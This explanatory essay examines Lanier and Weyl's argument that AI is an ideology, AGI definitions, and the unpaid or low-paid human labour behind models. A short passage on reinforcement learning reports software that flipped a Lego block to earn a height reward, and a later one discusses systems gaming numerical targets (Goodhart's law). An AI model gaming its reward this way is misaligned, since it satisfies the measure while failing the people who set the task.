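# The Argument That AGI Is an Ideology, Not a Technology

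## The 2020 essay and its five claims

The argument that artificial general intelligence is an ideology goes back to *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology*, an essay by Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl published in Wired on 15 March 2020. Lanier and Weyl, both researchers at Microsoft, argued that "artificial intelligence" (AI) refers to a political and social belief rather than a kind of machine. The belief is that software designed by a small technical elite can and should become independent of people and eventually replace most of them. An ideology in this sense is a set of beliefs that guides what people build and fund and that serves some interests over others. Lanier and Weyl also thought the belief was false, which is a separate claim, since a belief can serve someone's interests and still be true.

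The essay responds to a worry about China, which Lanier and Weyl call the "usual narrative" of an AI race. In this narrative, China will outstrip the West because its state can direct money centrally and collect data without the limits that liberal democracies impose. AI needs more and more data, and the power that first reaches superhuman intelligence will probably dominate the rest, so Western privacy becomes "a luxury we cannot afford". Lanier and Weyl reply that the West's weak point is its faith in AI, not its attachment to privacy. If nobody can win the race as the narrative describes it, a democracy that gives up privacy to win loses more than it gains.

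Lanier is a computer scientist and musician who coined the term "virtual reality" in the early 1980s, according to Edge's *Q & A With Jaron Lanier* (2006). He founded VPL, an early virtual-reality company, and was later chief scientist of the start-up whose purchase took Google into face recognition. Weyl is an economist who founded the RadicalXChange Foundation, which promotes new designs for markets and voting. The title page of a later paper he co-wrote, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues' *How AI Fails Us* (2021), lists him under both the foundation and Microsoft. Both men worked for Microsoft but wrote the Wired essay for themselves, and Lanier remarks on his website that he has to keep his thoughts on technology separate from the company. The separation matters because Microsoft was funding much of what they criticised. *How AI Fails Us* reports that Microsoft, which "employs some of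 us", had put $1 billion into OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT.

### The terms of the argument

Most of what people now call AI is machine learning. Programmers write a procedure that gradually adjusts a very large set of numbers until the software's output fits a set of examples, instead of writing the rules for sorting a photograph or continuing a sentence themselves. The examples are called training data, and the finished numbers, together with the program that runs them, are called a model. In 2020, many commercial systems depended on supervised learning, which uses examples that people have labelled by hand, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog".

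Language models are first pretrained on a huge body of text, most of it written by people. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to lower −log *p*, and so raise *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word the writer chose. Almost every adjustment in pretraining therefore traces back to a choice a person made.

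In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a rule scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires no worked examples, but someone has to choose the task and the scoring rule, and a careless choice gives odd results. *The State of AI Ethics June 2020* (Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 2020), a digest of that spring's writing on the subject, describes how engineers who wanted software to stack a red Lego block on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The software earned the reward by flipping the red block over, which raised its underside without stacking it.

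An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, using tools such as a web browser, with little human input between steps. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

When the Wired essay came out, OpenAI's GPT-2 was a well-known text generator. OpenAI had pretrained it on more than 8 million documents, and its short stories took strange turns and did not fully hang together. In late 2026 the leading systems combine pretraining with extensive reinforcement learning, write and run software, and work as agents for long stretches without a person's help. Lanier and Weyl took their examples from the earlier period, when it was easy to see how much a model depended on the people who had labelled its data.

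### The five claims

Lanier and Weyl did not number their points. Set out separately, the argument comes to five claims, and they need different kinds of evidence.

1. *"AI" names a way of describing software, not a set of techniques.* Lanier and Weyl contrast the term with "nanotechnology", which refers to a measurable scale, whereas "AI" refers only to tasks that people happen to regard as intelligent. Engineers used to file software that altered faces in pictures under image processing; fifteen years later companies were calling the same thing AI. A program that tells cats from dogs allows two descriptions. One can say that a machine has learned to see, or one can say that a great many people supplied examples and so, between them, pinned down the visual difference between a cat and a dog. What Lanier and Weyl call "the AI way of thinking" is the habit of always choosing the machine that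 sees. It is an autonomy framing: it describes software as an independent intelligence where one could describe people working together through software. The choice matters to Lanier for practical reasons. As he told UnHerd in 2023, the way people characterise the technology can influence their options for handling it.

2. *The systems run on human contributions that the description hides.* The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising the essay a few months after it appeared, put the hidden work at "millions, if not billions of hours". In China the industry of data labellers is at least known, and its workers get wages. In the West people mostly hand over their data in exchange for free services. Search engines show the same pattern, since many of the results that make them valuable lead to Wikipedia, which volunteers write. The claim joins two things that can come apart, dependence on people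 and concealment of them. Wikipedia is a case of dependence with hardly any concealment: its name stands on the results page for everyone to see, and its editors still get no share of the search company's revenue. If that is the typical case, then a change in how people talk about software will not be enough to get anybody paid.

3. *The replacement of people by autonomous systems is a "mirage".* Lanier and Weyl spend the least argument here. They treat the mirage as given and go on to what follows from it. Their general ground is that no intelligence, human or machine, is ever fully independent, because what counts as an achievement depends on other people who give it a point. That supports a modest reading of the claim, on which software will always need people somewhere, to supply data or to set its goals. It does much less for a stronger reading, on which no software will ever do most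 of the work that people now do for a living. A world in which a few thousand people set the goals and everyone else is out of a job would satisfy the modest reading and refute the stronger one.

4. *Belief in such replacement concentrates wealth and power, and suits authoritarian rule.* The economic half goes by steps. If people credit a result to the software, then the reward seems to belong to whoever owns the software. The contributors look like users and not workers, so nobody owes them wages. Investors who think that automation is the future then pass over products that would give people more to do. For the political half, Lanier and Weyl compare the belief with technocracy and with central planning, which also hoped to hand most human judgement over to systems that a few experts design, and they find it unsurprising that the Chinese Communist Party should welcome it. The comparison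 shows a likeness between ideas. It does not by itself show that the idea of AI has made any government more authoritarian, which would take evidence of another kind.

5. *Democracies should therefore build systems that involve, credit and pay people.* Lanier's name for the part about credit and pay is data dignity, and for the part about involvement the essay's main example is Taiwan, where citizens had formed a data cooperative. The last line adapts the old saying about the triumph of evil and the good men who do nothing. All that an automated dystopia needs in order to triumph, Lanier and Weyl write, is "that liberal democracy accept it as inevitable". Lanier has kept to the programme since. In a lecture of 2023, UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), he described large models as a collaboration among all the people whose text and images went into them, and proposed tracing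 which of their contributions had most influenced a given output. In May 2026 he was still giving interviews on a future in which people earn money for being creative.

The essay's title relies on its point about words, which proves little alone, because a term can be vague and good for marketing whatever the software behind it will be able to do. Most disputes over the essay are about whether autonomous AI is a mirage. If it is not, and autonomous systems come to do most paid work, their makers would still have built them from what people wrote and recorded, and the proceeds would go to fewer owners than ever. Paying contributors would then be more pressing as a matter of fairness, but the other argument for it, that software gets better when the people behind it understand it and take part, would no longer hold. If Lanier and Weyl are right about the mirage but employers and ministers do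 not believe them, the harm comes from that mistaken belief, as firms cut jobs in favor of machines that cannot do them. Someone can therefore be persuaded by the parts of the essay about money and power and still think its forecast is wrong.

Lanier and Weyl write "AI" throughout and never "AGI", although the "superhuman intelligence" in their first paragraph is much the same thing. In 2021, Siddarth, Weyl and their colleagues did discuss AGI by name, but they chose not to make it their target because the term describes an end state and leaves out what companies are doing now. Many of them also thought the end state was too poorly defined to oppose, and they feared that attacking it would make it seem a more legitimate goal. Even so, OpenAI's definition of AGI includes both things the Wired essay objects to, autonomy and outperforming people at their work, and many people now use "AGI" to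 mean the ideology that Lanier and Weyl described.

### Where the view came from

Lanier had held the core of the view for twenty years. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), published on the website Edge, he attacked a creed of six beliefs that he named cybernetic totalism. They include the ideas that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that people are no more than such patterns, and that computers will overwhelm everything else, including people, "maybe in about the year 2020". AI, he wrote, "is better understood as a belief system instead of a technology", which is very nearly the title of the later essay. He based his argument on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He argued that a machine may pass because it has become more like a person or because the judge has become less like one.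 Lanier thought that people were already lowering themselves in this way, as when Americans took out loans they did not need to improve their scores from credit-rating software. The manifesto also contains an early form of the claim about wealth, since Lanier most feared a gulf between the very rich and everyone else. On responsibility, it states: "There is no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility." Some of its predictions have dated badly. Lanier expected software to stay brittle and hard to write however fast the hardware became, and on the record of the previous half century he ruled out computers that would work as expert engineers. Programs that write usable code are now common, but his point about lowered standards does not depend on that forecast.

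Fourteen years later, in *The Myth Of AI* (2014), Lanier separated AI techniques, which he praised and had worked on himself, from the mythology around them. His main example was translation. Researchers spent three decades looking for a compact algorithm that could translate between languages using two dictionaries, without success. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere got usable results by matching new documents, phrase by phrase, against many existing translations. Because news and slang change daily, Lanier said, the services must gather fresh examples every day from millions of human translators, who do not know about it and receive nothing, while their pay from ordinary work declines. He rejected the comparison with makers of buggy whips, whom the car put out of business, because the new system still needs the translators. He likened the owners of the big computers to priests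 who tell people that they are building pyramids for a god. On physical danger, he imagined cheap flying robots that kill, controlled first by terrorists or bored teenagers and then by software. He argued that the robots do the harm in either case, so politics should deal with them and with the people who can get hold of them, and that talk of a rogue algorithm is a distraction. His argument rested partly on his view that no algorithm in 2014 was good enough to run the drones. China and the defence of democracy appear in neither of these earlier essays, only in the Wired piece.

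## What it means to call AI an ideology

The title of the Wired essay contains two claims, that AI is an ideology and that it is not a technology. The claims need to be tested separately, because people can build an ideology around a technology that exists and works.

### A scale and a judgement

Lanier and Weyl contrast "nanotechnology" with "AI" on the grounds that anyone with the right instrument can measure size, while people change their minds about which tasks take intelligence. They attribute the renaming of face-altering software as "AI" partly to marketing, because the name lends software "an air of magic". They do not discuss how much the methods changed in the fifteen years between the two names. If engineers had moved from hand-written rules to trained networks in that time, the new name would also have reflected a real technical change.

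The same cat-and-dog classifier can be described as a machine that learns to see or as software built from examples that people supply. Lanier and Weyl say that a description in terms of people is always available. That seems right, but both descriptions can be true, and each explains something the other leaves out. The labellers' role explains why a classifier repeats their mistakes and fails on animals that nobody thought to include, while the machine's role explains why the program can sort photographs that no labeller saw. Lanier and Weyl prefer the description that includes people because the other can distract from human responsibility. That is a good reason to choose words with care, and it would hold even if the machine sorted photographs better than any labeller.

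They also give two philosophical reasons for dropping the autonomy framing. The first, which they call the humanist objection, is that people have a special place in the world and are the ultimate source of the value on which any AI depends. Someone can accept this claim about people's worth and still expect machines to do most jobs. The second, the pluralist objection, is that no intelligence is ever fully independent of other people, which is their general ground for calling replacement a mirage. But this is as true of humans as of machines. A surgeon depends on her teachers, her suppliers and the patients who want to get well, and a hospital can still replace her with another surgeon. It is hard to see how that dependence would protect her job from a robot.

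The fact that people define AI by their own judgement does not show that AI is not a technology. Many ordinary words pick things out by what they do. "Clock" covers devices that use pendulums, quartz crystals or caesium atoms, which share no mechanism, and whether something is a poison depends on the body that takes it in, yet clocks and poisons are real. To reach their conclusion, Lanier and Weyl would have to show that the judgement behind "AI" is so loose that nobody could say whether a given system counted as AI.

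*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) comes closest to supplying that argument. It describes intelligence as what philosophers call a thick concept, one that describes behaviour and also rates it as good. Measuring intelligence requires first deciding which behaviour counts as intelligent, and that decision draws on people's values in a way that telling the time does not. However, the paper puts health and well-being in the same class, and the comparison with health limits how much the argument shows. Doctors argue over borderline cases, and ideas of what is healthy have changed with people's values, yet medicine still has something to study. Intelligence may likewise be a matter of values in borderline cases and still have clear ones.

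Lanier and Weyl hold a more moderate view than their title suggests. They call themselves great enthusiasts for deep networks, the layered, trainable models behind most current AI, and they say that "AI", if it is more than marketing, is best understood as one of several competing philosophies of computing. They object to the philosophy, so "AI is an ideology as well as a technology" would have been a more accurate title.

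### Label, false belief or programme

In their essay, Lanier and Weyl use "ideology" to make at least three charges against AI. They treat it sometimes as a marketing label, sometimes as a false belief (the "mirage"), and sometimes as a programme that steers money and research. Evidence for one charge is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The history of the name is good evidence for the charge that AI is a marketing label. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the marketing back to the term's origin. John McCarthy coined it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. He and his co-applicants needed a name to cover a mixed set of problems, and they wanted to keep their distance from Norbert Wiener's neighbouring field of cybernetics. Funders later lost patience twice, after a 1966 report in the United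 States and a 1973 report in Britain both found great enthusiasm and poor results. During these "AI winters", work on speech, images and translation went on, often without the AI name. Siddarth and colleagues add that, by Google's count of words in English texts, "artificial intelligence" was still less common in 2019 than at its peak in 1988. The name has gone in and out of fashion, but if the research survived while the name was out of favour, the label described real work.

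Bender also objects to grouping unlike systems under one name. A chess engine, a program that predicts protein shapes and a chatbot are separate systems built for specific purposes, and she argues that calling them all "AI" suggests one flexible learner. This is a fair complaint about many product announcements, but it fits language models less well, because a single model can translate, write code and summarise a contract.

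Showing that the belief in autonomous AI is false requires evidence that the systems cannot do what believers expect of them. Neither the history of the word nor the motives of its users can settle that. Soap makers profit from the belief that washing hands prevents disease, but the belief is true. In 2014, Lanier compared the owners of big computers to priests who have people build pyramids for a god. The comparison persuades because readers already know that the god does not exist. Lanier shows who gains from the belief in AI, but he takes for granted that the belief is false.

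Bender does offer evidence about the systems themselves. Her main example is ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It followed simple rules, such as turning "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" Its best-known version played a psychotherapist, a role that required almost no knowledge of the world. Weizenbaum expected people to lose the illusion once they saw the rules, but his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Bender argues that people understand language by imagining a mind behind the words and asking what it meant, and that they do the same with text from a machine, which in her view has no mind. This is a strong reason to distrust the impression that a chatbot understands. It has much less force when someone can check the output without relying on that impression, for example by running a program or putting a proof through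 a mechanical checker.

She also draws on a 2022 survey by Deborah Raji and colleagues, who went through a database of documented failures. They found AI products that failed because the task was impossible, the engineering was bad, the product met conditions its makers had not foreseen, or the sellers overstated what it did. Most work on AI, including proposals to regulate it, assumed that the products functioned. This is the right sort of evidence for calling a belief false, but it refutes only particular claims about products sold up to 2022 and leaves open what later systems can do.

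Some of the best evidence for the charge that AI is a programme comes from people who support the programme. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind state in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) that human-level intelligence is an implicit or explicit "north-star goal" for many in the field. They trace the goal from the Dartmouth meeting to the mission statements of today's leading companies. Bender cites worldwide investment in AI of $252.3 billion in 2024. Private investors supplied $150.79 billion of this, 26% more than the year before. In the first half of 2025, AI firms received 64% of all funding for American start-ups. These totals are weaker evidence than they look because they include every company that sells something as AI, and an investor in AI invoice software may have no view on AGI.

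The effect on research is easier to see in the work that lacks support. A researcher quoted in *Unsocial Intelligence* knew of no grants offered in 2023 for studying consciousness in AI. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) call the general mechanism the "goal lottery": incentives, circumstances or luck lead a field to adopt goals with too little scientific or social merit. One of their cases is deep learning, which gatekeepers pushed aside for decades while industry committed itself to expert systems, programs that relied on rules people wrote by hand. The case shows that a whole field can settle on a goal for bad reasons. It also shows that today's leaders were once outsiders, so an approach's popularity or unpopularity does not show whether it will work. The paper also describes an "illusion of consensus", in which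 everyone uses the word "AGI" and assumes that the others mean the same thing by it.

Of the three charges, the one about a programme has the best evidence, and it doesn't depend on whether AGI is possible. Siddarth, Weyl and their co-authors developed the argument in this sense in December 2021.

### "Actually existing AI"

*How AI Fails Us* criticizes what it calls "actually existing AI" (AEAI), a name adapted from "actually existing socialism", the phrase for socialism as governments practised it rather than as theorists imagined it. Siddarth and colleagues defined AEAI by the stated aims of the most powerful laboratories of 2021, which shared commitments to human competition, autonomy and centralization. They rejected two easier definitions. Defining AI by its tools, such as neural networks, would be too narrow, because the tools have changed over the field's history, statisticians use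 them too, and a list of tools leaves out the labor and natural resources that the systems consume. Counting all digital technology as AI would only repeat the marketing.

Human competition is the aim of matching and then surpassing people. OpenAI's mission statement describes systems that "outperform humans", and Yann LeCun, who founded Facebook AI Research, said his goal was "human-level AI". The motto of DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, "Solve intelligence, then use that to solve everything else", doesn't mention competing with people. But Siddarth and colleagues reason that the motto presents intelligence as one thing with one solution, and that since people have intelligence, a solution would at least have to outdo them. They concede that DeepMind's practice often avoided focusing narrowly on comparison with humans.

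Autonomy means that the machine works without human input and oversight. OpenAI's statement explicitly describes "highly autonomous systems." In Hassabis's motto, the intelligence goes on to solve everything else itself. LeCun's short statement does not mention autonomy, and the 2021 paper relies on the rest of his writing to attribute that aim to him. None of the three statements mentions centralization, which Siddarth and colleagues present as a practical consequence of the other two commitments, not as a goal.

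The textual evidence is therefore strong for OpenAI and weaker for the other two. Mission statements also serve to attract staff and investors, so they are uncertain evidence of what a laboratory does from day to day. The 2021 paper states its objection much more clearly than the Wired title does. It argues that the danger lies in rushing to exceed human abilities with technologies such as transformer networks (the design behind today's language models) and reinforcement learning. It does not consider the technologies themselves dangerous, and it describes many of them as useful.

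Their deeper objection is that intelligence is social and relational, so the idea of an autonomous intelligence rests on a misunderstanding of what intelligence is. Their first argument comes from prehistory. Anatomically modern humans improved their stone tools very slowly until they had institutions for communicating and remembering together, which suggests that much of what looks like individual cleverness belongs to the group. The second comes from computing. Writing down one person's preferences among all the possible course schedules for a single semester at a typical university would take more space than all the world's computers have. No system can work out the best answer to problems of that size alone, so any system that can communicate with other people or machines does better by doing so. They also respond to the idea that a general machine can in principle compute anything another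 machine can. This holds only with unlimited time, and in any finite time different designs do far better at different tasks.

All this counts against an intelligence that works in isolation, but less clearly against AGI. A language model is pretrained on a large part of the written record, the collective memory that early toolmakers lacked. Programs can exchange messages with people and other programs, and a general system can give a task to a specialised one. A large group of machines that pooled their work would meet every condition that Siddarth and colleagues set for social intelligence, but could still exclude most people.

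"Autonomous" can mean acting without relying on other people's contributions or acting without their supervision. The evidence from stone tools and course schedules bears on the first meaning. OpenAI's definition is mostly about the second, since a system can work unsupervised however much it relies on the people whose text trained it. The 2021 paper makes a different argument about supervision. A system that pursues a numerical target on its own tends to do well on the number and badly on what the number was meant to measure, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. This argument treats autonomy as dangerous, and so assumes that it is possible. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI safety researcher, proposes machines that stay unsure of their goals and keep checking with people, which Siddarth and colleagues see as a step toward their own view.

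### Defining AGI by performance

If "AI" is only a way of talking, nobody should be able to state a test for it. Morris and colleagues tried to state one for AGI. They compared nine earlier definitions, from the Turing test to OpenAI's, and derived six principles. The most important here is to look at capabilities, not processes, so a system need not think as people do or be conscious to qualify. Performance in the laboratory is also enough, because law and custom may prevent a capable system from being deployed.

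Morris and colleagues then graded systems on performance and generality. They measured performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people fluent in English. "Emerging" systems do as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" systems reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and "expert" systems the 90th. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give the remaining thresholds as the 99th percentile for "virtuoso" and a score above every human for "superhuman". A narrow system reaches its level on one clearly defined set of tasks, while a general system does so on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "emerging AGI" because they were competent at short essays and simple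 code but not yet at most other tasks. They placed OpenAI's definition of AGI, which sets the threshold at replacing labor, near the top of the scale.

This largely answers the comparison with nanotechnology. Although a percentile is not a physical measurement like length, two laboratories could use it and agree. The framework also weakens the link between AGI and autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the framework treats autonomy as a separate matter of how people and systems work together, not as a condition for being general or capable. On this definition, a very capable system could remain a tool that a person directs at every step. OpenAI chose to include autonomy in its definition, but others can leave it out.

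In their chart of the levels, Morris and colleagues put Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service through which software sends small tasks to human workers, at level 0, "No AI". They file it under "general" because people can do almost anything. A worker who labels a photograph on request is thus part of a system that is not AI. If a company uses the same worker's labels to train a classifier, the result is AI, and the description no longer mentions the worker. The two arrangements do differ, since the trained classifier can keep running without the worker. Lanier and Weyl would reply that the classifier still depends on the labeling the worker did.

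Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the levels of AGI proposed by Morris and colleagues depend on value choices. Morris and colleagues present the levels as a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, but the best scale for risk may not be the best one for progress, and choosing between them requires deciding which risks matter. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find the exclusion of physical tasks unexplained, though Morris and colleagues do comment on it, saying that physical abilities seem to lag and add to a system's generality without being essential. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object that the tests compare a machine with individual people, when it could be compared with a firm, a research community or a whole society. They point out that the scheme is modelled on the car industry's levels of driving automation, which critics accuse of making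 one future for transport look like the natural destination. Ranking systems by level encourages people to aim for the higher levels. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not consider value choices a flaw, but think they should be acknowledged and debated in public, so the definition remains usable despite their criticism.

Others object to the details. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replaced the simple division into narrow and general with five levels of generality, and the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) prints the two schemes one after the other. No procedure determines who may revise the levels or choose the tests, so the laboratory that wrote the framework still controls both. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) makes the opposite complaint to the essay's, arguing that a definition based on performance is empty because it does not tell researchers what to build. Morris and colleagues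 accepted this drawback when they deliberately left mechanism out.

The more serious weakness is that the measurement does not yet exist. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also from Google DeepMind, divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show what share of people the system beats in each faculty. The profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. The researchers consider existing tests too few and too public, with large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and social cognition. By early 2026, AGI had a testable definition based on performance, but nobody had run the full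 test.

Burnell and colleagues also accept a consequence that supports Lanier and Weyl's argument. They want to grade whole systems, including the software "harness" that gives a model its tools and instructions. The score then depends on the harness, much as if a person became more intelligent on picking up a calculator. It therefore measures a combination of parts, and somebody has to decide which parts to include. Burnell and colleagues include the tools but not the people who wrote the training data, just as schools leave out a pupil's teachers when they mark an exam. This is a reasonable way to find out what a system can do, but it would be a poor way to decide who should share in the proceeds.

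### Neighbouring critiques

Other writers mean something different when they call AI an ideology. Ali Alkhatib, whose short 2024 essay Bender builds on, defines AI as a project that shifts authority and autonomy from individuals to centralized power. He was answering Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who would call something AI if the task takes a person effort or training, if the system's behaviour emerged from examples or search instead of explicit code, and if it decides with some independence. Alkhatib thinks a definition should be based on what a system does to the people subject to it, not on how engineers build it. His definition suits a case like a welfare office that uses a scoring program to avoid responsibility for its decisions. But if AI centralizes power by definition, nobody can investigate whether it does, a problem that Lanier and Weyl avoid.

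In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres link the origins of the goal of AGI to a group of overlapping movements they named TESCREAL, an acronym they coined. The group includes transhumanism, which hopes to enhance people through technology, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the people of the far future. By Bender's account, they trace these movements through shared members and texts back to twentieth-century eugenics, which ranked people by inborn intelligence. Lanier and Weyl suggest a different ancestry in technocracy and central planning. Both are claims about descent or likeness, and a goal with an ugly history can still be achievable. An executive may also want AGI for the revenue without having read any of these authors, and some members of these movements are among those who fear AGI most.

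Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans (also a co-author of *How AI Fails Us*) make an argument close to the Wired essay's in a 2025 article in Science. They argue that large models are cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, rather than early versions of intelligent agents. Such technologies let people draw on information that others have accumulated. This view keeps the essay's best point, that the output depends on people's work, and drops the claim that AI is not a technology. The description fits a model fresh from pretraining, which has learned to continue text that people wrote. It fits less well when an agent has learned to complete tasks by trial and error, because it may use methods that no person showed it.

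## The human labor inside AI systems, and proposals to pay for it

Lanier and Weyl's second claim is that AI systems depend on people's work and that the usual description of these systems hides that work. The dependence is easier to check, because people contribute to a current language model at several stages and some of the numbers are public.

### Where people enter a model

Most of the text used to train AI models comes from people who wrote it for readers, employers or friends and never meant to contribute. Meta pretrained the largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is as much text as 100 million books. Most training collections consist mainly of web pages, forum posts, computer code and books. Hardly any of the people who wrote this material received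 money from the companies that trained on it.

After pretraining, a model can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers hire people to write sample answers and compare the model's answers. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who supplied answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to about 33,000. It then trained a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that predicts the rankings. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so raters should prefer an answer that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring answers more likely.

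The raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The judgements of a few dozen people had made up for a more than hundredfold difference in size. This supports a lesser-known point in Lanier and Weyl's Wired essay, that people who choose their examples carefully can train a system at far lower cost. They conclude that developers should pay every contributor. InstructGPT is weaker evidence for that, since OpenAI got the improvement by paying 40 people and paid nothing to the people who wrote the pretraining text.

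Developers now also pay specialists such as lawyers, doctors and programmers to write hard tasks, along with rubrics that list what a good answer should contain and how much each item is worth. For *HealthBench* (2025), a test of medical advice, OpenAI recruited 262 physicians who between them had practised in 60 countries, and they wrote 48,562 grading criteria for 5,000 conversations. HealthBench only measures models, but similar rubrics can be used to train them through reinforcement learning, where another model scores each answer against the rubric and one doctor's judgement can shape thousands of answers she never sees.

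Users are the most numerous contributors. They rate answers, correct mistakes, and show by their next question whether the last reply helped. In August 2025 Anthropic told people with personal Claude accounts that, unless they opted out, it would train on their new conversations and keep them for up to five years. This resembles the exchange of data for free services that Lanier and Weyl call an "off-the-books barter".

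AI systems depend on human labor at every stage, although those that learn by trial and error may need less new human data than the 2020 essay assumed.

### What the work pays

Pay for this work varies widely. In January 2023 Time reported that workers in Kenya, employed by the outsourcing firm Sama, took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter to keep it out of ChatGPT. In September 2025 the Guardian reported that American raters who grade Google's Gemini for the contractor GlobalLogic started at $16 an hour, or $21 with specialist knowledge. Some told the paper they had as little as ten minutes to read, check and grade an answer.

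At the upper end, the recruiting company Mercor said in October 2025 that its more than 30,000 contractors earned over $85 an hour on average, and over $1.5 million a day in total. Taken at face value, those figures imply about 17,600 hours of work a day, or about 35 minutes per contractor. The hourly rate is good, but for most of these people the work can only be an occasional supplement to other income.

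The companies that organise data work have become large. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge AI had taken in more than $1 billion in 2024 and its rival Scale AI about $870 million. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. Still, the two firms' combined 2024 revenue was less than 1% of that year's worldwide corporate investment in AI, based on the total in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*.

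These workers are literally "hidden," to use Lanier and Weyl's word. They work through intermediaries, usually under confidentiality agreements, and many do not know whose model they are improving. American companies pay such workers too, many of them in poorer countries, so the essay's contrast between China, where a "shadow workforce" labels data for wages, and a West that relies on barter is out of date.

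Lanier and Weyl thought secrecy was wasteful as well as unfair. They compared data workers with Toyota workers in the 1970s and 1980s, who could improve the production process because they understood it. A rater who doesn't know what a system is for can hardly help improve it. The comparison is plausible, but they cite no measurement of what data workers would add if companies told them more.

### The translation example

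Lanier's usual example of hidden work is machine translation. In 2014 he argued that translation services need new human translations every day.

This was a fair description of the systems of the time, which worked largely from tables of phrases. If translators had rendered a French phrase one way in 80 of 100 documents and another way in the other 20, the program assigned the two versions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a second component chose the one that read best. A new slang term had no entry in the table until someone had translated it.

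In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) studied PaLM, a Google language model that had learned to translate without a collection of translations prepared for the purpose. They found more than 30 million pairs of translated sentences, in at least 44 languages, in its pretraining text. When they trained smaller models without such bilingual material, the models translated worse, though the difference shrank as the models grew. PaLM's training text therefore included translators' work, and nobody had paid them for that use of it.

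The need for daily translations has weakened more. A language model can learn a new word from ordinary posts in one language and infer from context how to translate it, or look it up on the web when a user asks. This requires people to keep speaking and writing the language, but few of them are translators. A model that gets no new text can still translate, and it becomes outdated only gradually. Translators do supply some new data when they correct machine drafts, which has become a common form of the job.

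Lanier's example therefore still holds for the translations people made in the past, but much less for the ones they are making now. This affects what kind of payment makes sense. A wage pays for future work, which workers can withhold. If every translator stopped work tomorrow, a model that has already learned from their old translations would lose nothing. Their claim on its earnings is closer to a songwriter's claim to royalties, which rests on fairness or law rather than on the power to withhold work.

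Lanier also responded to the objection that translators are rewarded with free or cheap services. He called such benefits informal, and compared people who live on them to a musician who has to play a gig every day and earns nothing when she or her child is ill. Jobs, savings and property exist because people fall ill and grow old. This argument does not depend on how translation software works, so the change in technology does not weaken it.

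### Does the description hide the workers?

A company could depend on people and still credit them fully, so Lanier and Weyl need evidence that the autonomy framing takes credit away from somebody. A sale at Christie's in October 2018 prompted researchers to look for it. The auction house sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by a machine-learning program, for $432,500, over forty times its $10,000 estimate. Christie's had announced that the picture "is not the product of a human mind". Obvious, a Paris collective, had chosen, printed and marketed the picture and received all the money. The program had learned from old paintings on WikiArt. Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist, had posted online the code that Obvious seems to have reused with slight changes. Neither he nor the researchers who invented the method received anything.

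*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments based on the case. Participants read a short account of how people make AI-generated art. In one version the work sold at a prestigious auction house, and in the other it broke copyright law and drew a fine. The account described an artist who trains the algorithm on the inputs, a curator who picks the picture and takes it to auction, a technologist who creates the learning algorithm, and a "crowd" whose work supplies the inputs.

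The first experiment measured how humanlike participants thought the AI was. Those above the median gave the AI an average of 4.75 points of responsibility, compared with 3.03 from the rest. They also gave more to the technologist and the crowd but no more to the artist, so the artist's share of the total was smaller. This is only a correlation, and people who see a machine as humanlike may differ in other ways.

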